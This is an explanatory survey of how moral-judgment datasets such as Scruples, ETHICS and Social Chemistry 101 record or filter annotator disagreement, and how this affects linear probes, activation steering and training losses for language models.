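# Annotator disagreement and vote distributions in probing language models on contested moral questions

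## Majority labels, vote distributions and judgments that survive reflection

Datasets of moral judgments pair short descriptions of conduct with several people's verdicts. Researchers use them to train and test language models, and to find out what the models represent internally about right and wrong. People disagree on many items, but most datasets keep only the verdict that got the most votes on each.

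In an invented case, a man stays away from his sister's wedding because she did not invite his partner of three years. He tells the story and asks whether he was in the wrong. Of 100 readers, 60 blame him and 40 do not. An annotator is anyone whose verdict on an item is recorded, whether a paid worker or a forum member who votes, so this item has 100 annotators. The majority label is the single verdict that most annotators gave, in this case "in the wrong".

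A second man read his sister's diary aloud at a family dinner, and 97 of 100 annotators blame him. This item gets the same majority label as the wedding, so a model that learns from majority labels can't learn that one case divides people and the other hardly does. The label also hides how easily the wedding verdict could have gone the other way. Many datasets have only a handful of annotators per item. If five people judge the wedding, drawn at random from a population that splits 60 to 40 against the first man, the majority clears him in about 32% of draws. For the diary, a majority of five clears the second man in about one draw in 4,000.

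The remedy is to keep the vote counts. A vote share is the fraction of an item's annotators who gave a particular verdict, and a soft label is the full set of vote shares, used as a training target in place of the majority label. The wedding's soft label is (0.6, 0.4). *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) kept the vote counts for 32,000 real anecdotes of this kind. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on soft labels because a classifier already outputs a probability for every class, so a majority label discards information the classifier could have expressed.

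Controversy is how evenly an item's votes split, from unanimity to an even division. One standard measure is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the vote share of verdict $j$. With two possible verdicts it runs from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (half and half). The wedding scores 0.97 and the diary 0.19. Entropy ignores which side is ahead: had 60 people cleared the man and 40 blamed him, the score would still be 0.97.

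A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and it produces its answer from the hidden state of the last token (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*). A probe is a small model, usually linear, that learns to predict a label from these hidden states. To train a linear probe for a yes-or-no label, a researcher runs labelled texts through the language model, stores a hidden state $h$ for each, and adjusts a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ until $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, a number between 0 and 1, is as close as possible to the labels. This training does not change the language model.

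The technique comes from work on image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and described them as a way to test whether a given layer contains information about some factor. They contrasted a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would warn a person in time to run. Similarly, a linear probe detects information that a layer holds in an easily usable form, and can miss information that is harder to extract.

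The term "moral probe" covers instruments that measure quite different things, depending on their labels. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six linear probes, one for each category of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness and loyalty. Each probe used 40 pairs of sentences, 32 for training and 8 for testing, and each pair matched a sentence with moral content to a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson took each probe's weight vector $w$, scaled to length one, as the "direction" for that kind of moral concern. This is a sensible way to study how a model organises moral topics, but because the labels only separate moral text from neutral text, the probes don't measure whether a model distinguishes right conduct from wrong.

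### From label noise to perspectivism

Dataset builders long regarded disagreement as a defect. *Learning from Disagreement*, a survey by Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), describes the usual routine, in which two or three experts label each item and an adjudication step turns their answers into one "gold" label. Where experts cost too much, a crowd of paid non-experts labels the items and an algorithm combines their answers. The most widely used algorithms assume that each item has one true label, which annotators report imperfectly. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates the hidden labels and each annotator's error rates together. In the wedding example, this method would treat the 40 dissenters' answers as evidence that those annotators are unreliable.

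Taking the majority label is more defensible than its critics sometimes suggest. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, grants that a majority vote makes sense for questions such as whether a picture contains a bird, because people who look properly will mostly agree. Plenty of disagreement is also error. Uma and colleagues report that in one large collection of judgments about what pronouns and similar expressions refer to, 64.3% of items contained some disagreement, but ambiguity accounted for only 12.6% of those.

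A majority label discards the votes that disagree with it. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued that the spread of a crowd's answers on a sentence measures the "range of reasonable interpretations". Cases that fit their argument turned up even in tasks that nobody expected to be subjective. For example, Uma and colleagues show a photograph whose gold label was "street", although all of its annotators had called it "inside city".

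In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) traced disagreement to differences between annotators, ambiguity in the item, and the circumstances of the moment, since the same person may answer the same question differently on another day. They noted that differences between people matter little for questions of fact but quickly matter more once opinions and values are involved, so they should matter a great deal for moral judgments. Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences that remain after slips of attention are excluded. She preferred "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the two views cannot both hold. That correction is useful for a photograph but less obviously right for the wedding, since many people who blame the man think that those who excuse him are mistaken.

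This work led to perspectivism, the view that annotators' differing verdicts should be kept as data rather than removed as errors by majority vote. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) distinguishes a weak form, in which researchers gather many verdicts but may still reduce them to one, from a strong form, in which they keep all the verdicts through training and testing. In one of the paper's examples, thirteen radiologists read 427 images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. The majority labels therefore did not match any single radiologist's full set of readings.

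Strong perspectivism has since become common practice in research on subjective tasks. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, surveyed more than 110 works and found the field moving towards predicting the distribution of answers. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) applies the approach to the moral classification of texts by modelling each annotator separately. The older view has not disappeared, though. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical framework that allows for either one truth shared by all annotators or a truth that varies from person to person, and it includes a test of which assumption better suits a given task.

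### Popular verdict, controversy and reflected judgment

Perspectivists argue over whether to keep annotators' votes, which is a separate question from what the votes are evidence of. For a moral item, they could be evidence of at least three things.

One candidate is the popular verdict, which is what most people say, and another is controversy, which is how divided they are. Both can be calculated from the soft label. The third is the reflected judgment, which is the verdict a person holds after time to think, relevant information, opposing arguments or discussion. Suppose the 100 annotators of the wedding story take a night to think, hear the best case for each side, and learn that the sister had room for thirty guests and invited nobody's partner. When asked again, 85 of them might blame the man. If they instead decide that a sister should have made one exception, perhaps only 30 would.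 The split might also stay at 60 to 40, with everyone better at defending their side. The original soft label of 0.6 and 0.4 is compatible with all three outcomes, so the reflected judgment can't be calculated from it.

The original story in that example didn't mention the limit of thirty guests, so the second round of verdicts is arguably about a different item. Researchers who study reflection have to decide which facts they can add without changing the question. This problem doesn't arise when annotators only sleep on the question or hear arguments about it.

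Annotators can also agree without having thought much about the case. Ninety-seven people may blame the man with the diary because it did not occur to them to ask why he did it. Reflective stability, the degree to which a verdict survives reflection, is easy to confuse with consistency. Within-person instability is how often the same person gives a different verdict when asked the same question again. An annotator who answers "in the wrong" on Monday and again on Friday shows none, but she may never have heard a good argument for the other side and might change her verdict at the first one she hears.

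Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related formal distinction between the value problem and the norm problem. The value problem is to predict $P(j \mid q, \pi)$, the distribution of judgments $j$ that a population $\pi$ would give on a moral question $q$. The norm problem is to produce a judgment together with a valid derivation of it from the principles of some moral theory. The two are independent, because a model could match the population perfectly without being able to justify its judgments, or reason impeccably from a theory that the population rejects. A soft label is an estimate of $P(j \mid q, \pi)$, so predicting the popular verdict and predicting controversy are both part of the value problem.

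The reflected judgment fits neither description neatly. It is a fact about what people would say after reflection, and it doesn't depend on any moral theory being true, but almost no dataset has recorded people's judgments under that condition. Philosophers have different accounts of what makes a judgment considered, and some would add that even considered judgments can be wrong.

The distinction between quick and reflected judgments holds even if there is no moral truth beyond agreement for reflection to get closer to. Aroyo and Welty come close to this view, holding that truth, except in mathematics, is relative and has more to do with people agreeing than with anything else. Someone who equates moral truth with consensus still has to choose between the consensus of people who thought about the wedding for a minute and the consensus of the same people a week later, and the two may differ.

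### Reading and editing a model's concept of wrongness

Suppose a developer finds a direction in a model's hidden states that predicts the label "in the wrong", and uses it as a monitor. If the direction tracks the popular verdict, the monitor will fail to flag conduct that most people excuse at first but would condemn on reflection. If it tracks controversy, the monitor will score the wedding higher than the diary because the wedding divides people more, which is roughly the reverse of what the developer wanted.

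*Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on acceptable goals and values, requires more than agreement with an average rater, because one moderate answer can hide groups of people with incompatible values. If the annotators in the wedding example rated the man's fault from 0 to 10, and the 60 who blame him each gave 8 while the 40 who do not each gave 1, the mean would be 5.2, a rating nobody gave.

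Mislabeling the vector that a probe finds matters more when the vector is also used to change the model. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, train probes for values such as equality and courage and then add a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the model's internal activations, $x \mapsto x + \alpha w$ (leaving out a scaling constant), where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same kind of operation with directions for moral foundations. If $w$ is mislabeled, the edit changes something other than what the developer intended. For example, a developer who mistook a controversy direction for a wrongness direction and pushed along it might get a model that hedges on questions nearly everyone considers settled.

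A more ambitious proposal depends even more on naming the concept correctly. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research, suggests finding a model's internal concept of whatever its makers want it to pursue, then pointing the model's planning process at that concept. The post concedes that aiming a superintelligent system at a target that is not quite right would be fatal. Commenters doubted that trained models contain a planning process that anyone could redirect this way. They may well be right about that second step, but anyone who reads or edits a model still faces the first one, knowing which concept they have found.

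It is also hard to tell from ordinary data which judgment a probe follows. When 97 of 100 people blame someone, and would still blame him after a week of argument, the popular verdict is "wrong", controversy is low and the reflected judgment is "wrong". A probe could follow any of these and get the same score. Liga and colleagues describe a similar problem with the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". A component that shifts the model's answer might respond to moral content, to judgments of conduct by any standard, or just to the word "morally", and researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities using prompts of one kind. They therefore wrote prompts that vary one property at a time. The equivalent here is a set of items on which first opinion and reflected judgment differ, and such items are most likely to be found among contested cases.

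Reflected judgments are expensive to collect, but hundreds of thousands of votes already exist, so it would be useful to know whether the pattern of votes on a moral item helps predict the judgment people would reach after reflection. It probably does in easy cases, since most 97-to-3 verdicts would be expected to stay on the same side. In harder cases like the wedding, the vote share alone is little help in predicting which way people would move, or whether they would move at all. For these items, the votes would have to contain information beyond their proportions, and a probe would have to be able to learn it.

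## How Scruples and other moral datasets record disagreement

The votes in Scruples come from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where members describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other members reply with a verdict. Lourie and colleagues took posts and comments from November 2018 to April 2019 and used rules and text patterns to turn each thread into a dataset item, which they call an anecdote.

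Users can edit their posts after reading the replies, and an edit may reveal the verdict. To avoid this, the team used the original text, which a bot copies into the comments, and dropped any post whose copy they could not find.

Commenters vote by writing an abbreviation, such as YTA for "you're the asshole". The team counted only comments that reply directly to the post, because a reply to another comment may be off the point or may answer that comment's verdict. If a comment contained two abbreviations, they took the first, unless a word such as "but" or "however" between them signalled a change of mind. Each vote falls into one of five classes:

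| Abbreviation | Who is in the wrong | Share of votes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | the author | 29.8% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| NTA | the other party | 54.4% | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| ESH | everybody | 4.8% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| NAH | nobody | 8.9% | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| INFO | impossible to say without more information | 2.1% | 0.93 | 0.78 |

The shares are for the 2,500 anecdotes in the development set, which researchers use to tune models. For the last two columns, the team labelled 625 comments by hand and compared those labels with the automatically extracted ones. Precision is the fraction of votes assigned to a class that belong there, and recall is the fraction of a class's actual votes that the patterns found.

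Scruples has 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 judgments. The median anecdote received eight votes, but the mean is 19 because some threads drew thousands.

Two anecdotes can have the same majority label, "other", even when commenters agreed much more about one than the other. In the first, a man who doesn't live in the author's building has parked there again after the author told him not to. Spaces are short, and the author wonders about having the car towed. Fourteen commenters blamed the car's owner, one asked for more information and nobody blamed the author. In the second, the author has kept quiet about a friend who is cheating on his wife. Seven commenters blamed the author and eight did not.

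A researcher who wants a yes-or-no target has to decide how to merge the five classes. In one anecdote, a stranger asked for sex and the author sent them to the address of a Holocaust museum. The votes were 17 for "author", 38 for "other", 5 for "everybody" and 2 for "more information". If only the "author" votes count as blame, 27% of voters blamed the author. The figure rises to 37% if the researcher adds the "everybody" votes, which also blame the author, and leaves out the two requests for information.

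### Who voted, and what they had read

The annotators are self-selected forum members who came across a thread and cared enough to comment, and the counts don't reveal their ages, countries or beliefs. Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another. "Other" votes outnumber "author" votes by almost two to one, which could mean that the forum is lenient or that people tell their own side of a quarrel favourably, but the votes don't show which.

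Commenters could also read earlier verdicts before giving their own. The forum places the reply form above the comments, which may have limited the influence of those verdicts, but nobody knows which commenters read them first. If they did influence one another, this would violate the team's statistical model, which treats the votes on an anecdote as independent. The model also assumes that the number of votes is unrelated to how they divide, which is doubtful if disagreement attracts comments.

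The text patterns used to extract votes missed 14% of "nobody" votes and 22% of requests for information, so the dataset understates how often people declined to blame anyone. About one in eleven of the votes recorded against the author was a misreading. On an anecdote with eight votes, one misread comment shifts a vote share by 12.5 percentage points.

A dataset can include much more information about the people making the judgments. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive 4,554 online comments were. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment, so each comment has at least 24 ratings. Every annotator also answered a questionnaire about their moral values. Annotators from China, Brazil and Egypt gave significantly different ratings from the others. These ratings can't stand in for moral verdicts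 because they concern offensive language rather than wrongful conduct, but they let a researcher see which people disagree, which Scruples does not.

### Paired actions and vetted workers

The other part of Scruples, Dilemmas, contains 10,000 pairs of briefly described actions. Lourie and colleagues extracted the actions from the titles of the anecdotes, paired them at random, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick the less ethical action in each pair. Five workers judged each pair, and another five judged each pair in the development and test sets so that the team could estimate how well people predict each other's answers.

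All five workers thought that not escorting one's sister home was worse than getting upset with customer service. On another pair, three thought it was worse to throw a man out of a hobby group for carrying a concealed gun than to coax a date into trying new foods, and two thought the opposite. Lourie and colleagues attribute that split to the politics of gun control in the United States. The two workers in the minority presumably had no strong objection to the coaxing and thought the expulsion was justified.

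Other close votes may not reflect moral conflict. The Scruples team observed that random pairing often produces two actions where neither is clearly worse. Five people choosing between two harmless acts will often split 3 to 2, as will five people who disagree deeply about guns. In *Everyone's Voice Matters*, Wan, Kim and Kang (2023) used five datasets of subjective judgments to train a model to predict from text alone how much annotators would disagree. The model's squared error was largest on Dilemmas, perhaps because many of the close votes were arbitrary, though the small number of votes per pair could also explain it. Dilemmas doesn't record the workers' backgrounds, so they couldn't check whether these accounted for the disagreement.

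Lourie and colleagues also vetted the workers before letting them contribute, using a program called MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation). *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* describes its purpose: some paid annotators give careless answers to earn more, and finding them by hand is tedious. The program estimates each worker's reliability and each item's correct answer together, without any known answers to start from. Its model of an annotator is

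$$P(a_{ij} = a \mid t_i) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[a = t_i] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a).$$

Here $t_i$ is the true answer to item $i$, and $a_{ij}$ is worker $j$'s answer. The worker is trying with probability $\theta_j$, and then gives the true answer. Otherwise the worker picks answer $a$ with probability $\xi_j(a)$, regardless of the item. The model therefore cannot represent a worker who tries and sincerely disagrees with most people.

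Suppose a worker reads every pair carefully and sides with the minority on 30% of them. If MACE takes the majority's answers as true, she counts as right 70% of the time. So does a worker who tries on 40% of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Both would get a reliability score of about 0.4, so a cut-off that excludes the coin-flipper would also exclude the dissenter. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) argues that filtering out supposed spammers distorts the distribution of labels. It also relates MACE to Dawid and Skene's older method, which also assumes one true answer per item.

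This vetting probably makes Dilemmas look more unanimous than it would with an unscreened crowd, but nobody has measured by how much. Lourie and colleagues released the qualification answers as extra training data, which may make it possible to measure the effect. Davani and colleagues used a test that is less likely to remove dissenters. They mixed five plainly inoffensive comments into each person's task and dropped anyone who misjudged even one. This catches inattention on comments where hardly any sincere person would disagree, and people's answers to the contested comments don't affect whether they are dropped.

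### How much eight votes can establish

Even if every vote were independent, sincere and correctly extracted, eight would be very few. Take an anecdote on which five commenters gave one verdict and three gave the opposite. Let $p$ be the share of the whole forum that would give the first verdict, and suppose that before seeing any votes one considers every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. This assumption is called a uniform prior. The probability of getting five such votes out of eight is proportional to $p^5(1-p)^3$, so after the votes the probability density of $p$ is

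$$f(p) = 504\,p^5(1-p)^3,$$

where the constant makes the total probability equal 1. Statisticians call this curve the Beta(6, 4) distribution. Its mean is 0.6, and the middle 95% of it runs from about 0.30 to 0.86. The same eight votes could easily have come from a forum with a large majority for the first verdict or from one that mostly rejects it. The probability that $p$ is below one half is 130/512, or about one in four, which is the chance that the real majority lies the other way.

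The same calculation gives a 40% chance that the majority label is wrong for the cheating friend, where the vote was 8 to 7, and a 34% chance for any 3-to-2 dilemma. Unanimous votes are more reliable, but they don't establish consensus. After a vote of 14 to 0, as with the towed car, there is still a 5% chance that more than 18% of the forum would dissent. After a vote of 5 to 0, there is a 5% chance that more than 39% would.

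The uniform prior is convenient, but Lourie and colleagues instead estimated a prior from the whole dataset, which draws each anecdote's estimate towards the typical pattern of votes. This is a better prior, although the estimate for an anecdote with eight votes then depends heavily on the votes for other anecdotes.

Dependence between votes makes estimates of $p$ even less precise. If any two votes on an anecdote have a correlation of $\rho$, beyond what $p$ itself explains, $N$ votes are worth about $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, eight votes are worth fewer than five.

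Threads with few comments also tend to look less controversial than they are, because small samples underestimate entropy on average. An evenly divided forum has an entropy of 1, but the entropy of eight random votes from it averages 0.90, and that of five votes averages 0.83. A probe that learns to predict raw entropy may therefore partly learn to recognise the kind of story that attracts many comments.

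Estimating a 60-to-40 split to within five percentage points takes about 370 independent votes. Lourie and colleagues collected that many for only 20 of the dilemmas, by asking 1,000 additional annotators to judge them. They tested whether a few underlying traits, such as how much weight a person gives to harm or to fairness, could explain the pattern of answers. A simple linear model of such traits explained very little of it.

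### Filtering for agreement in ETHICS

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, took the opposite approach and filtered out disagreement. Their dataset, ETHICS, has more than 130,000 examples meant to test whether models know widely shared moral judgments, so they told writers to avoid divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Other workers then labeled each example again, and the researchers discarded those with too much disagreement. For longer stories, they used the same forum as Scruples, with a much stricter threshold for agreement.

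| Part of ETHICS | Who judged each item | Rule for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Justice, deontology (duties), short commonsense stories | 5 workers | at least 4 agreed |
| Virtue (does a trait fit a character?) | 3 workers | all 3 agreed |
| Utilitarianism (which events are more pleasant?) | 7 workers | a majority agreed with every step of the ranking |
| Long commonsense stories | forum voters, at least 100 votes | at least 95% of votes for one verdict |

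Five workers can't reliably identify a contested item. If a short version of the wedding story from the previous section, which divides people 60 to 40, reached this stage, at least four of five randomly chosen workers would give the same verdict 42% of the time. In a fifth of those cases, it would be the minority's verdict. The instructions to writers probably kept most such stories out of the dataset, but any that got through have labels that look as reliable as those on cases of obvious cruelty.

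The 95% threshold for the long stories is not necessarily stricter, because ETHICS adds up the upvotes on the comments that gave each verdict, whereas Scruples counts the commenters. A thread might have 20 verdicts, 12 against the author and 8 in favour. The 12 hostile comments have 1,960 upvotes in total, most of them for one witty reply, and the other 8 have 40. The thread is contested by the Scruples method, with 60% against the author, but qualifies as consensus by the ETHICS method, with 98%. Upvotes include the views of many people who never write a comment, but they also favour comments that are early, visible or funny.

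ETHICS also includes about 1,000 unlabelled contested stories, for which the leading verdict had between 40% and 60% of the vote. The wedding, at 60%, would just qualify, and the diary from the same section, at 97%, would go into the main set. A story that divides people 80 to 20 would appear in neither set, so the dataset has no long stories from the broad middle range where most people agree but a sizeable minority does not.

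Hendrycks and colleagues used the contested stories to test whether a model's uncertainty indicates that people disagree. They measured how often a model was less certain about a randomly chosen contested story than about a randomly chosen clear one, where guessing would give 50%. The best of three models, RoBERTa-large, scored 69%, and the other two scored 58% and 56%. These were small models from 2018 and 2019, trained on the filtered labels, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. It does show that a model can learn clear verdicts well without its confidence reliably indicating which stories are contested.

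They also asked workers in India to judge the short test stories, and the majority answers matched the existing labels 93.9% of the time. The team suspected that idioms and misunderstandings caused many of the mismatches. The agreement is high, but the stories had already passed a filter for agreement among English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain.

Rules that require annotators to agree remain common. Liga and colleagues accepted an item only if at least two thirds of annotators picked the option the researchers had intended as better and also recognised the intended standard, such as morality or etiquette. This is reasonable in an experiment that compares moral prompts with non-moral ones, because an item that doesn't vary the intended property is useless.

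*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) applies a narrower filter to MoralChoice, a collection of two-action dilemmas. It keeps only the ambiguous scenarios in which annotators agreed that exactly one action breaks the moral rule in question. These scenarios can still be dilemmas, because people can agree that lying to a dying patient breaks a rule and still disagree about whether to lie.

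### Corpora that keep the differences

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) records disagreement by keeping conflicting rules side by side instead of counting votes on a verdict. The team showed paid workers 104,000 one-sentence situations and asked for general rules that each brought to mind. Of these situations, 30,000 were titles from the same forum, but the team ignored the forum's votes. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the rules include that injuring people is unacceptable and that wanting revenge is OK. The dataset contains 292,000 rules.

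Workers then estimated what portion of people would agree with each rule, choosing from five ranges: under 1%, about 5–25%, about 50%, about 75–90%, and over 90%. The researchers asked them to record the judgment that the rule expressed, not their own. If workers rejected a rule, they were to use the agreement estimate to mark it as controversial. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) reuses the five ranges to compare language models with people.

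A worker's estimate of what others think can be wrong in ways that a vote on the worker's own view cannot. The annotation guide gives "It's okay to have an abortion" as its example of a belief that divides people about evenly. Of the five workers whose answers Wan and colleagues reproduce for almost the same sentence, three chose "controversial", one chose "common belief", and one thought that people only occasionally believe it. Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers rate each of 400 rules, and found that women and city dwellers tended to expect slightly more agreement than others did. The team collected 365,000 sets of ratings for 292,000 rules, so most rules have only one worker's ratings, and the data can't show whether workers' estimates differ on them.

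Several recent corpora keep individual judgments but have few per item. One exception among the forum-based collections is *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), which retains every commenter's verdict on 22,451 newer posts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), three annotators from a pool of five judged each item and chose the moral principles behind their verdicts. The study used the majority label as a "pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth", and kept the full spread of principles. That spread can show that three people condemned the same act for different reasons, which a vote of 3 to 0 does not record.

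*Learning Moral Diversity* used 23 trained annotators, who each labelled about a seventh of the tweets on average, giving roughly three labels per tweet. A few annotators supplied most of the labels, so it is hard to tell whether an unusual label reflects the annotator or the tweet. *MM-SCALE* (2026) shows annotators in the United States and Britain a picture of a setting and asks how acceptable various actions would be there. Annotators could optionally give demographic information, which allows comparisons between groups.

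### What a probe learns from filtered labels

Research on what models represent often uses filtered labels. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) uses ETHICS to build examples of value concepts and look for those concepts inside models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) uses ETHICS and the Commonsense Norm Bank, which recasts items from ETHICS, Social Chemistry and other sources in a single question-and-answer format.

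A probe trained on the long ETHICS stories learns only from cases in which at least 95% of the votes went one way. It can learn to separate the two labels very accurately, but its score for a case in between is an extrapolation. If it gives the wedding 0.6, nothing in its training links that score to a 60% share of the votes. The score might be middling because the model represents the case as contested, or only because the story is worded unlike the training examples. High accuracy on a test set that passed the same filter can't distinguish these explanations, because that test set has no contested cases either.

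The label in the commonsense part of ETHICS records whether the narrator *clearly* should not have acted as described. For the short stories, writers described one act that was clearly wrong and another that was not clearly wrong. A perfect probe for this label should give a contested act a low score, since most contested acts are not clearly wrong. A developer who reads that low score as "permissible" would mistake widespread disagreement for approval.

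Filtering is still useful when researchers first look for any moral signal in a model, because clear cases avoid the sampling error of eight-vote labels and make a failed probe easier to interpret. Researchers can then run the trained probe on unseen contested stories. The unlabelled ETHICS set can show whether scores move towards the middle when people are divided, but not whether they follow the side with more votes. Testing that requires vote counts, and the most precise ones in Scruples come from threads with hundreds of comments. Choosing only those threads is also a form of filtering, because stories that attract so many comments are probably not typical moral problems.

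## Turning a set of votes into a training target

Training adjusts a model to make a number called the loss as small as possible, so the choice of loss determines what the model learns from a set of votes. Suppose anecdote $i$ has $N_i$ votes, $Y_{ij}$ of them for verdict $j$, and the model gives that verdict a probability of $\hat p_{ij}$. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer. When people disagree about the answer, there are several ways to calculate it. Lourie and colleagues compared three, which are, with $m_i$ standing for the majority label,

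$$L_{\text{majority}} = -\sum_i \log \hat p_{i m_i}$$

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i\sum_j \frac{Y_{ij}}{N_i}\log \hat p_{ij}$$

$$L_{\text{counts}} = -\sum_i\sum_j Y_{ij}\log \hat p_{ij}$$

In the wedding story, 60 of 100 annotators blamed the man. If a half-trained model gives "in the wrong" a probability of 0.9, the next training step raises that probability when the target is the majority label, 1, and lowers it when the target is the soft label, 0.6.

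A model trained on majority labels learns how often the majority blames the author in stories like this one, rather than what share of people blame him. The majority blames him in 68% of such stories when each has five voters, and in about 98% when each has 101. Adding annotators therefore makes the model more certain, even though opinion is as divided as before.

The loss on raw counts treats every vote as a separate training example, so a thread with 4,000 votes weighs as much as 500 threads with eight votes each. In Dilemmas, where every pair has five votes, the soft and count losses are equivalent.

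Soft cross-entropy has a useful property, which *Distributions In, Distributions Out* spells out. For vote shares $p$ and predictions $q$,

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the votes, which the model can't change. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the prediction is from the votes, and is zero only when they match. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* compares soft labels with majority labels on photographs, the politeness of texts, and whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers trained only a small network on top of fixed embeddings (vectors from a model they left unchanged), which is close to how a probe works. Soft labels reduced the divergence by 32% on the photographs, 16% on politeness and 13% on the sentence pairs. (The paper gives 32% as the average, but its figures average about 20%.) Accuracy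 on the majority label stayed about the same on the first two datasets and rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs.

Soft labels also reproduce the sampling errors described in the previous section. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, instead trained on one randomly drawn vote per item, redrawn on every pass through the data. Drawing "in the wrong" 60% of the time has the same average effect as a target of 0.6, so the expected loss is identical. Yet when the model trained on five votes per photograph, random draws lowered the cross-entropy against the full set of votes from 0.586 to 0.560, with a gain in all five repetitions. When the model could learn from all the votes, the two methods performed equally well. The gain may not carry over from photographs of everyday objects to moral stories, but most moral datasets also have few votes per item.

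### Separating controversy from model uncertainty

With all three losses, the model outputs a single probability for each verdict. Lourie and colleagues point out that a prediction of 0.5 could then mean either a 50% chance that everybody picks the verdict or certainty that half of people do. The first is model uncertainty, or doubt about the vote shares, and the second is a prediction of controversy.

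They changed the model's last layer so that it predicts a whole distribution over possible vote shares. They used a Dirichlet distribution, which for two verdicts is the Beta curve from the previous section. The model computes a raw score $z_{ij}$ for each verdict, as before, and turns it into a positive parameter $\alpha_{ij} = e^{z_{ij}}$. With $A_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}$, the average predicted share is $\alpha_{ij}/A_i$, which is what an ordinary classifier would output from the same scores. The total $A_i$ adds information about the spread, since a larger total means a narrower range of likely shares.

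The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual vote counts, which the Dirichlet-multinomial distribution gives as

$$P(Y_i \mid \alpha_i) = \frac{\Gamma(N_i+1)\,\Gamma(A_i)}{\Gamma(N_i+A_i)}\prod_j \frac{\Gamma(Y_{ij}+\alpha_{ij})}{\Gamma(Y_{ij}+1)\,\Gamma(\alpha_{ij})}.$$

The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole, with $\Gamma(n+1) = n!$. The Scruples paper has $\Gamma(N_i)$ and $\Gamma(Y_{ij})$ where the standard form has $\Gamma(N_i+1)$ and $\Gamma(Y_{ij}+1)$. These factors depend only on the votes, so they don't affect what the model should learn, but the paper's version breaks down whenever a verdict has no votes, because $\Gamma(0)$ is infinite.

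Compare two predictions for a story with two possible verdicts, one with parameters (1, 1) and the other with (50, 50):

| | (1, 1) | (50, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted share | 50% | 50% |
| Middle 95% of predicted shares | 2.5% to 97.5% | 40% to 60% |
| Chance that eight votes split 4 to 4 | 11% | 26% |
| Chance that eight votes are unanimous | 22% | 1% |
| Loss if the votes split 4 to 4 | 2.20 | 1.34 |
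| Loss if all eight votes blame the author | 2.20 | 5.28 |

The predictions (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give a 50% share, but only (50, 50) represents high confidence that people are split. It does better than (1, 1) if the votes divide evenly and much worse if they are unanimous. Soft cross-entropy can't account for that confidence, because it gives a prediction of 0.5 the same loss, 0.69, whether the votes are evenly divided or unanimous.

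Entropy puts a number on each kind of doubt. If $p$ is a set of shares drawn from the model's predicted distribution and $\bar p$ is the average prediction, then

$$H(\bar p) = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] + \big(H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}[H(p)]\big).$$

The expected entropy $\mathbb{E}[H(p)]$ is the controversy the model predicts, and the rest of the total entropy is model uncertainty. Both predictions have a total entropy of 1 bit, which divides into 0.72 of expected controversy and 0.28 of model uncertainty for (1, 1), and into 0.993 and 0.007 for (50, 50).

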